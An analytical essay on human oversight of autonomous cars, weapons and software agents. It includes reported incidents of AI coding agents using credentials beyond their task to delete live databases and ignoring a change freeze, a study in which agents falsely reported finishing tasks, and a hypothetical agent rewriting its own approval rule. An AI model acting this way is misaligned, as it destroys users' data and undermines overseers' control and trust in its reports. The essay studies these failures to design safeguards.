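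The software had detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 44.6 mph, the car covered about 20 metres a second. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly the braking could build up to that figure, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop, or just over two seconds of travel at that speed. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped just short of her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was only about 22 metres away, too close to stop within those limits.

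At that moment the software detected an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. Nothing alerted the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and not just to make an unavoidable one less severe.

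A rough calculation suggests that if the car had braked 1.2 seconds before impact, within the same limits, it would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. The delay made the crash worse, but the four seconds before the delay mattered more. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

That left the operator, whom Uber required to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her failure to monitor as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked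 the recordings that would have revealed distraction.

The operator was on the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because she could override the car at any time. But the design relied on her most when its software was failing, and long periods of uneventful driving had given her little reason to keep watching. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

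### The Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves much of this responsibility to companies. A car counts as self-driving only if the government authorises it, and it must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Each authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

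Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. This is a version of the intervention test, and it draws the line close to the boundary between SAE's levels 2 and 3. The NTSB describes Uber's test car as being in "autonomous mode", but the car would have failed the Act's test because Uber designed it to rely on an operator to monitor it. The operator's inattention would not have changed that, since the Act's test depends on what the feature is designed to do.

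Suppose an authorised car, while driving itself on a motorway, pulls into another car's path. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, commits no driving offence. The regulator instead holds the company responsible, and can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance. If a taxi has no user-in-charge on board, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

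This seems right for a fault like the one in Tempe, since only Uber could have made its software keep the tracking history. Companies also have a reason to be honest with the regulator, because giving it false safety information is a crime. The Act is less convincing about handovers. If the car asks the user-in-charge to take over and she doesn't, she becomes responsible for the driving again once a set period ends. She may have been legally watching a film when the request came. The warning gives her more time than the operator in Tempe had, but she still has to work out what is happening on the road.

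In June 2025, the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are already common in some US cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week by February 2026. In California, it needs one state permit to run the cars and another to charge passengers. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, does not approve the software beforehand, but it collects crash reports and can require a recall. Waymo confines its cars to areas it has mapped. When a car's software requests help, remote staff respond with guidance but do not steer the car.

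In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It was designed to pull over for safety after a collision, and its software did not recognise that she was underneath. As it pulled over, it dragged her about 20 feet and injured her further. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later.

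Waymo reports that in 127 million miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo chose the comparison itself, but it publishes its methods and the gap is large. The figures can't yet support a similar claim about deaths, because only one or two would be expected over that distance at the average American rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

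Some failures do not appear in such averages. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses stopped for children, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded more cases after an earlier fix. That same month, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm. This had worked while few cars needed help at once, but during the power cut the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars stopped and blocked traffic.

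In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to the company, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Unlike Uber's test car, it braked hard even though it could no longer avoid a collision. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school at drop-off time. Even perfect braking may be too late once a child runs out, so an overseer also has to consider the speed the car chose several seconds earlier.

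### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

The person overseeing a weapon has to judge whether it will hit the right target. Most militaries and campaigners agree that a person should have some say in this, but they disagree about which machines take that say away.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" from the 2012 definition. The change makes little difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

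The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons in 2021. A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

British military doctrine of 2017 required much more of an autonomous system, which had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. The doctrine classed any system that followed predefined rules as automated. The Ministry of Defence later abandoned this definition. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the ministry to adopt a new one, but the government declined.

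| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | British doctrine, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmine | Excluded by name | Yes, a rudimentary one | No |
| Heat-seeking missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Yes | No |
| Drone that finds its own targets with a trained model | Autonomous | Yes | No, unless it understands its orders |

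The directive excludes mines and classifies "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, while the ICRC describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The other classifications come from applying the definitions.

A landmine explodes when enough weight presses on its pressure plate. After a soldier lays it, nobody chooses the victim or intervenes. If selecting a target only means reacting to whatever matches a condition, a mine selects targets. The directive defines target selection as identification, and a pressure plate arguably doesn't identify anything. But some naval mines compare a ship's sound and magnetism with stored signatures, and it is hard to say at what point a trigger becomes identification. The directive avoids the problem by explicitly excluding mines.

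Whether a heat-seeking missile counts as semi-autonomous depends on how its crew uses it. Normally, a pilot picks an aircraft and the missile then steers towards its heat. The directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into an area with many aircraft, to follow whichever was hottest, the missile would be selecting the target.

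A close-in defence gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx uses radar to find an incoming missile and determine whether it threatens the ship, then fires. The crew may have only seconds to respond, so in automatic mode the gun does this itself under an operator's supervision. By the strict specification test described earlier, it is still automation, because engineers wrote its rules. Under the directive, it counts as autonomous, but supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against objects such as missiles are exempt from the special review that other autonomous weapons need. In that review, senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before troops can use it, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case.

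The drone's target profile is learned, so nobody can fully state what the trained system will identify as a tank, whereas an engineer can state the weight that sets off a mine. The drone is semi-autonomous if an operator marks one tank on a screen and the drone follows it. It is autonomous if the operator sends it to find any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank is not a specific group under the directive.

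Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in between. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

None of the three definitions mentions learning. The directive deals with it through testing and review. Weapons that use AI must undergo tests of the AI's robustness, software changes require new tests, and a substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets can require a new senior review. This is sensible because a mine and a trained drone can both act without intervention, but a mine's trigger is much easier to test.

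The British definition is too narrow, whereas the ICRC's is too broad. It excludes the mine, but also a drone that searches for people and kills them, if the drone does not understand why its commander wants them dead. Under this definition, a government could use such drones and truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons. An AI agent that turns a commander's written orders into a plan may come closer to meeting the definition than any weapon of 2017 did, though whether the agent understands the orders is debatable.

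### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN had called for a binding treaty by 2026. As the convention's review conference approached, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) reported that states would discuss a possible basis for a future agreement. On the third day of the conference, the ICRC urged states to act to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). By the middle of the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted a large majority of the convention's members in favour of binding rules.

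That was not enough, because the convention works by consensus. The conference ended on 20 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to opposition from the United States and Russia. A group of experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

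### Human control or machine autonomy

Much of the disagreement over definitions comes from whether they are meant to judge how much control people keep over the use of force or what the machine can do on its own.

Landmines are a good argument for judging weapons by how much control people have over them. A landmine has no intelligence, yet most countries have banned anti-personnel mines because the mines can't tell a soldier from a child and may explode decades after a war. A rule about human control would address both problems by covering how long a weapon stays active, over what area, and against what, while a rule about the machine's sophistication would miss them. Directive 3000.09 already covers some of this by requiring a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further instructions. These limits confine a weapon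 in much the same way that driverless taxis are confined.

Identical machines can also be controlled differently. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission themselves, although in practice an operator has to approve each attack. It concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone has chosen to let it act alone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that software elsewhere may combine the sensor data, select the targets and decide when to strike, so inspecting only the drone could miss the most important choice.

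But permission is easy to change. An army that requires approval for each attack can drop the requirement in an afternoon, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the radio link that carries the approvals. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Someone worried about the next war, or about a weapon's next owner, therefore has good reason to regulate what the machine can do.

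A person can also have formal control over a system but exercise very little of it. Uber's rules gave the operator in Tempe complete authority to stop the car, but she wasn't looking at the road for almost all of the last six seconds before the crash. The directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vaguer than Uber's rules. Just Security reports that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is true, but the vagueness also makes a violation hard to prove.

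A US Senate committee tried to make the phrase more precise in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft would require ways to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and records of how the weapon selected targets. The military would also have to track failures and near misses, and could not use AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of these requirements apply to the machine, but they are meant to make human control possible. They depend on testing, but the Pentagon had asked to cut the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds.

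The directive may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same month, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year.

Human control is the better standard for judging a particular attack, because the laws of war bind the people who order the attack and because the standard covers mines as well as drones. But it can't replace examining the weapon itself, because officials who approve a weapon before it is used can't know whether an operator will have time to follow the supervision plan under fire. They can measure how often the weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, how quickly it stops when ordered to, and what it does when the radio link fails.

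## Computational action: code, messages and money

Computational actions happen in software and include running code, sending messages, moving money and altering data. They can finish before anyone knows they have begun, whereas a drone needs minutes to reach its target and even a car on a collision course usually leaves someone a second or two to brake. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted files at that rate, which is more than 460 a second.

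Software actions are also easy to repeat, and the program that performs them is easy to copy, so one mistake can occur at thousands of companies on the same morning. An agent in Leeds can wipe a server in Singapore as easily as one in the next room. Software often acts through a person's account, so a shop usually can't tell whether a signed-in customer or her agent clicked "buy".

Action in software also has some advantages for oversight. Software can record every step, and engineers can rehearse an action on a copy of the data and sometimes restore the earlier state. Many institutional actions also happen in software. When a bank's program freezes a customer's account, for example, engineers can use logs and rollback to trace and reverse the change in the account system, but the customer's right to object applies to the decision about her.

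### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

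The router still contained an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch formerly used to turn on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

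From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept trading after each order was complete.

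Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it didn't want and owed about 3.15 billion dollars of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than 460 million dollars.

Senior staff saw at the opening that positions were piling up in an internal account. The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but no software enforced it and the monitoring screen didn't show it. If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, they would have passed 2 million dollars in the first second. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. One attempted fix was to remove the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which let orders activate Power Peg on those servers too.

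This was automation by the strict specification test, because people had written every rule the router followed. Staff were on the loop, since they could have disconnected the router at any moment, but Knight had given them no procedure for deciding when to do so. The SEC also found that Knight had checks earlier in the chain but no adequate ones where the SEC's rule required them, at the point where orders left the router for the market.

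### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a test environment. According to Gizmochina, the agent ran into a mismatch between account credentials. Without asking Crane what to do, it searched the code, found an access token (a kind of password for programs) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at its cloud provider, Railway.

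An AI coding agent running Claude deleted a startup's database in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the cloud platform Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself and let a single call wipe both without asking for confirmation. The outage lasted 30 hours, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that months of data were lost. The agent afterwards wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That may well be accurate, though a language model can produce a plausible confession whatever the cause was.

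| | Knight Capital | PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people had automated | Sending orders to exchanges by written rules | Running the agent's commands; wiping backups along with a volume |
| What the system chose | Nothing that the written rules hadn't fixed | To look for another token, to use it, and to delete the volume |
| Which check was missing | A second look at the installation; an automatic stop when positions passed a limit | Confirmation before deletion; a token that couldn't reach live data; backups kept elsewhere |

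Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He has a point, because a narrower token would have prevented the deletion and separate backups would have made it much less serious. But the agent's choices still matter when designing such safeguards. An engineer at Knight could in principle have traced every path through the router's code, whereas nobody at PocketOS could have listed every way the agent might try to get around a credential problem. The safe assumption is therefore that an agent may use anything it can reach.

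In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although its user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). The freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code was helping to move a website between servers and deleted both the live systems and the backups. Nobody had reviewed the commands by hand or tested the backups.

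It is hard to say how often agents exceed their permissions. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. That is too many to be a few freak accidents, but it isn't a rate because it leaves out the tasks agents completed without trouble. Damage also doesn't always mean that an agent broke a rule. The token at PocketOS was valid, and Railway's system treated the deletion as an authorised request.

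### Agents with email and a wallet

Companies now offer this kind of access to consumers. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots, agents that work in the background, to ChatGPT subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects. They can also sign in to websites through a password manager, as Ortiz (2026) notes in *Dots opens up*.

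Purchases inside ChatGPT still need the user's approval, and a new screen lets users watch, stop or redirect background work. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes user-defined limits on what a Dot can do on its own and a separate check before it acts. In one OpenAI example, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves (OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The Dot does the reading alone and stops before the step that involves the shop, which is sensible but depends on the software identifying that step correctly.

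The shop may not know that it is dealing with software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 describe another ChatGPT agent that can work on websites where the user has signed in, and the session may stay open for later tasks. The model never receives the password, but its actions still reach the website through the account of a customer who has proved her identity. OpenAI also plans to give each Dot its own email address so that users can forward messages to it. If Dots also sent mail from that address, a landlord could at least tell that a Dot, rather than the user, had written to him.

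### Knowing when to hand back

An agent that can recognise its own limits needs less supervision. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in unusually realistic conditions in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents email accounts, a chat server, storage and free use of a computer's command line. For two weeks, twenty researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

The study describes its results using a six-level scale of autonomy from the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky, one of its authors. At level 2, an agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, such as sending an email or running a command. At level 3, it can also recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agent has to monitor its own limits and start the handover itself, rather than get stuck and wait.

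Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client when a dispute arose over a confidential message. It didn't properly verify that the confidential information was gone. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't.

Yet the same agents often asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone, and rarely used the means they had to schedule their own work. They also passed some suspicious emails to their owners. They were generally willing to ask, but they asked about routine matters and sometimes pressed on when the action was drastic, as the agent at PocketOS did when its credentials didn't match.

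The study can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for them and the scheduling software was full of bugs. The models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026, and later ones may be better at handing control to a person. But several of the failures involved people as much as models. Agents obeyed strangers who had no authority over them, and some mistook impostors for their owners. An agent that hands control to a person also has to verify that person's identity.

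### Limits that don't rely on the agent's judgement

Engineers can't yet rely on agents to stop themselves, so they put limits in the surrounding software. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which governs the data a program may reach, from *action control*, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them, at the moment it acts. Railway accepted the deletion because the token was valid, whereas action control would have checked whether an agent on a test task should be deleting live data.

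The simplest limit is a narrow permission. If the only token the agent could reach had worked solely on test data, PocketOS would have lost only a test database, even if the agent had made the same bad guess. But narrow permissions interrupt legitimate work, which tempts developers to grant broad ones. Where an agent needs to delete data or make payments, a person can approve those steps separately.

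A consumer's agent needs a limit on its total spending as well as on each purchase. If a user lets her agent spend up to 50 dollars on any purchase without asking, it could make 40 purchases of 49 dollars and spend 1,960 dollars without breaking the rule. Knight limited the price of individual orders in this way but had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. The SEC's rule requires brokers to have both kinds of limit. The payment system has to enforce the limit on total spending, so that it works even if the agent loses count.

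Trial runs let people see what an action would do before it takes effect. Terraform, the tool that Claude Code used in the website case, can list the changes it would make without making them. But a trial run protects the live system only if the two are kept separate, and PocketOS's agent could reach the real environment from the test environment it was working in. A trial run can also miss a fault if the new code is barely used. Knight installed its new code over several days, a few servers at a time, but the trading programme that would use the code didn't begin until 1 August, so the fault had little chance to show up on the early servers. Some effects can't be tested in advance at all, such as a landlord's reaction to a letter.

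Logs are of limited use unless someone or something responds to them. Knight's 97 emails were accurate, arrived an hour and a half early and named the faulty function. A program that refused to start trading after the first such error would have prevented the loss. Because agents can report their work falsely, as they did in *Agents of Chaos*, the surrounding software has to record each call and its result. Darapaneni and colleagues want the record to link the source data, the decision and its effect, so that an investigator can trace a payment to the document that led to it.

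Rollback works best for data that stays in one place, provided the backup is somewhere the agent can't delete it. It does little for an email that someone has already read. It can also do harm if the earlier state was faulty. When Knight's engineers removed the new code, they reactivated Power Peg on seven more servers.

### Two thousand steps and a hundred reviews

Suppose an agent runs the office of a small letting company and takes 2,000 steps a day. It reads emails, looks up tenancies, writes drafts, sends letters and pays contractors. One employee reviews its work. In an eight-hour day, she could spend nearly five minutes on each of 100 steps, but only about 14 seconds on each if she reviewed all 2,000.

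She could pick her 100 steps at random, or the company could sort the steps first. *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), from the design blog AI Guild Blue, proposes sorting them by stakes and reversibility. The agent carries out reversible steps without asking, and people can undo them or read a summary later. A written rule covers minor steps that can't be undone. Only steps that are both important and irreversible need a person's approval.

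Suppose 60 of the 2,000 steps fall into that last group because they pay someone, delete something or send a legal notice. The employee reviews all 60 before they take effect and spends the rest of her day checking 40 steps chosen at random from the other 1,940.

| Plan | Important steps reviewed, of 60 | Chance of reviewing any one of the other 1,940 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 steps at random | About 3 | 5% |
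| 60 important steps, then 40 at random | 60 | About 2% |

Sorting is clearly better when the labels are right, but it makes mistakes harder to find when they are wrong. Suppose that each day the agent sends one tenant another tenant's bank details, and the software labels the message as routine correspondence. Even if the employee recognises the error whenever she reads it, there is a 54 per cent chance that she won't have seen one of these messages after 30 working days. With random review, the chance would be 21 per cent. The 40 random checks are therefore worth keeping, although on most days they find nothing.

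The employee doesn't choose which steps reach her. The company that makes the agent usually supplies the categories, the letting company may change them, and software assigns each step to a category as it happens. If the agent does the sorting, review depends on an ability that Shapira and colleagues found lacking. A second model may do better, but it can also make mistakes. *Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) sensibly suggests that such classifiers may add reviewers but never remove them. At the letting company, written rules would send every payment above 500 dollars to the employee, and a classifier could send her other steps that looked odd. A mistake by the classifier could then waste her time or miss a step she should have seen, but it could never stop a large payment from reaching her.

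The rule can delay work. On a busy day, the written rules and the classifier might together select 150 steps for review when the employee can review only 100, so the other 50 have to wait until the next day. If the software instead lets them through after an hour, she moves from being in the loop to being on the loop for those steps, possibly without anyone having decided that she should.

Security testing offers an example of review at a single step. XBOW, an AI system that searches software for weaknesses, reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, where companies pay people who report such flaws. Its makers called it fully autonomous, but Mayoral-Vilches (2025) points out in *Cybersecurity AI* that the company's security team reviewed its 1,060 findings before submitting them. Reviewing the reports is far more practical than reviewing every probe that led to them, and it catches false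 alarms. It wouldn't prevent a probe from damaging the system being tested, because the review happens after the probe.

Reviewing an agent's steps one at a time can miss some harms. Forty small payments to the same contractor can each look reasonable even if they add up to too much. An agent can also do harm by failing to act, for instance by never answering a tenant who has no heating. The log then contains no step to review, so the employee finds out only if she checks what the agent should have done or if the tenant rings.

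### When software changes other software

Most of an agent's actions change the world but not the agent. An action that rewrites software, however, can change how the agent acts later. Many agents keep instructions and memories in files that the surrounding program includes in the model's input at every turn. These files can change what the agent does without changing its parameters, as can the growing record of an agent that learns in context. An agent may also be able to rewrite these files itself, and the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could modify all of their own operating instructions.

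Suppose the bank's agent has the instruction "Ask a clerk before freezing an account that receives a salary". On Sunday, the agent notes that clerks have approved the last 40 such requests and changes "ask" to "inform". The change harms nobody that day, but on Monday the agent freezes 30 accounts without asking. A reviewer who compares those freezes with the edited instructions will find that they match.

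Sunday's edit was the step that needed review, but it would have gone through without one if actions were sorted by stakes and reversibility. It changed one word in a text file, anyone could change it back, and it had no immediate effect. But restoring the file on Tuesday wouldn't undo a missed rent payment by a customer whose salary was frozen on Monday. An edit of this kind should get the same ratings for stakes and reversibility as the worst action it would allow.

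Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a tool from November 2026, checks proposed changes to a software project against a policy file. The file sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the project, and where Claude may approve changes. If several rules apply, the tool uses the strictest. Mawer likes the idea but objects that the permissive starter policy doesn't protect the files that instruct a company's AI agents, so an AI could approve a change to other agents' instructions with no person involved.

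The tool reads the policy from the project's main version, not from the proposed change, so a change that loosens the rules still has to pass under the old ones. Once it passes, though, the looser rules apply to all later changes. The policy file therefore needs the strictest rule in the project, and the agent should have no other way to edit it, though a coding agent with unrestricted use of the command line may well have one.

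Changes to a learning system are even harder to review. If an agent edits the threshold in the bank's freezing program from 0.9 to 0.8, a clerk can read the new line and work out roughly how many more customers it will affect. If the agent instead relabels 5,000 past payments and retrains the fraud model, she has to test the new model to estimate its effect before it replaces the old one. The bank can undo the change if it keeps the old parameters, unless other banks have already copied the new ones.

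Such a change does the most harm when it affects the model that reviews changes. Suppose the model catches 90 of every 100 harmful changes to the bank's software, and one of the ten it misses is a change to its own training data that lowers its catch rate to 70%. It now misses 30 in every 100, three times as many as before, and some of those may weaken it further. Asking the new version whether the change was safe doesn't help. The bank needs both a person and an older copy of the model, which the agent cannot alter, to review any change to the reviewing model.

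## What should decide how much oversight a system gets

No bank can have a person and an older model check everything its software does, so it has to decide which actions to check this carefully. The form of the action is a good place to start, because it affects how long an overseer has to step in and what she can fix afterwards.

| | Physical action | Institutional action | Computational action |
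| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Usually seconds or minutes, because something has to move | Instant to record, often days before it hurts | Milliseconds a step |
| Reversibility | None for death and many injuries | Formally easy; the consequences may last | Good for data with a separate backup, poor for messages |
| Visibility to those affected | Usually obvious | Low unless someone notifies them | Low until something goes missing or arrives |
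| Cases at once | One place per machine, but one fault can affect a fleet | Everyone the rule covers | Everything the account can reach, times the number of copies |
| Where a stop can go | On the machine or around it | Before the decision takes effect, or on appeal | Between the request and its execution |
| Who has legal power to intervene | Safety regulators | Courts, tribunals and data protection regulators | Often only the account's owner or the platform; sometimes a sector regulator |

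Computational actions are usually too fast for anyone to stop by hand once they have begun, while institutional actions leave more time. A benefits office can wrongly cancel a payment in an instant, but the claimant may not run short until her rent is due, so someone has a few days to notice the mistake.

Whether an error is reversible depends more on its consequences than on whether the record can be corrected, since restoring a benefit doesn't bring back a flat lost while payments were stopped. Visibility determines whether the people affected can help check the system. Someone hit by a car knows it, but a tenant whose bank details an agent sent to a stranger may find out only when money disappears.

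The number of cases can grow even when nobody copies a program. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that firms may build agents on similar models and overlapping data, and that these agents may converge on the same strategy without collusion. Several banks' agents could freeze the accounts of the same kind of customer in the same week, which would leave those customers with no other account to use.

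A brake or a fence switch can stop a machine whatever its software does. For an institutional action, the stop is often a delay, such as a week's notice before a payment ends. For an action in software, the stop has to be a check that runs as fast as the action, such as a spending limit.

A regulator's legal powers may cover only part of the chain from output to effect. Reed and colleagues give the example of Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law. Ofcom could investigate whether the platform X had dealt with the risk of users coming across illegal AI-generated images, but not the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service.

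Many actions take effect both in software and outside it. When software opens a valve at a waterworks, the command takes milliseconds but the flood takes minutes, so engineers can put one stop in the software and another on the pipe. When software freezes a benefit, engineers can restore the record, but the claimant still needs notice and someone to hear her objection. These actions often combine the speed of software with harm outside it, so they need the precautions for both.

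### Does autonomy defeat ordinary regulation?

Most regulation applies to the organisation that carries out an activity, such as a bank, whatever tools it uses. Reed and colleagues studied British and EU rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, along with the EU's AI Act, and concluded that autonomous AI undermines this approach. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

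1. Regulation holds an organisation responsible for a risk on the assumption that it knows about the risk and can control it.
2. Autonomous AI reduces the user's knowledge, because its actions are hard to predict and its explanations of them are unreliable.
3. It also reduces the user's control, because the AI chooses the means to its goal and acts without approval.
4. So rules aimed only at the user make it answer for risks it can neither understand nor control, and are unlikely to prevent the harm.

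An organisation can be legally responsible for what its system does, regardless of what it knew. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

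Reed and colleagues reply that regulators are in practice lenient towards organisations that followed official guidance, so a duty that looks absolute becomes something like due diligence. That makes foresight matter again. Knowledge also matters for prevention, since a bank can't fix a fault it can't find. But a fine can still lead the bank to buy different software or do without it.

The claim about knowledge is true of particular actions but weaker for kinds of action. A bank can't predict which account its agent will freeze on a given day, but it can predict that an agent with power over accounts will sometimes freeze the wrong one. A more serious difficulty is that different companies hold different parts of the knowledge. For example, a model's developer may know that it tends to invent a number when a field is blank, the firm that adapted it for banking may know that it fills in account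 numbers, and the bank may know that its older records have blank fields. None of these facts alone shows that the agent may invent account numbers, and commercial secrecy may keep anyone from combining them.

Regulation can even discourage a bank from looking for problems, because a bank that monitors very little can more plausibly claim ignorance. Reed and colleagues note that careful monitoring produces evidence that an organisation knew about a problem, and that evidence of bias a bank gathers for its financial regulator may also be used against it under data protection law and the AI Act.

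The claim about control does not separate how an agent behaves from what it can access. A bank that can't rewrite a supplier's model can still refuse to give the agent access to payments. Reed and colleagues accept this, and argue that reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough without technical limits on what it can do. They also warn that training may teach agents to get around such limits. Even so, the user has more control than their argument suggests.

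So the argument shows that rules for users alone leave out the people who know most about some of the risks. It doesn't show that users should escape responsibility, and Reed and colleagues would keep them as the main responsible party. Their remedies add to what users must do:

- Regulators would involve suppliers, at first through contracts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already makes firms that outsource work ensure that their suppliers report serious problems and open their data and premises to inspection. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which brings yearly self-assessments and tests.
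- An AI system would have to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation.
- Overseers would watch systems while they run, with access to logs and perhaps the power to suspend them. Software would do most of the watching.

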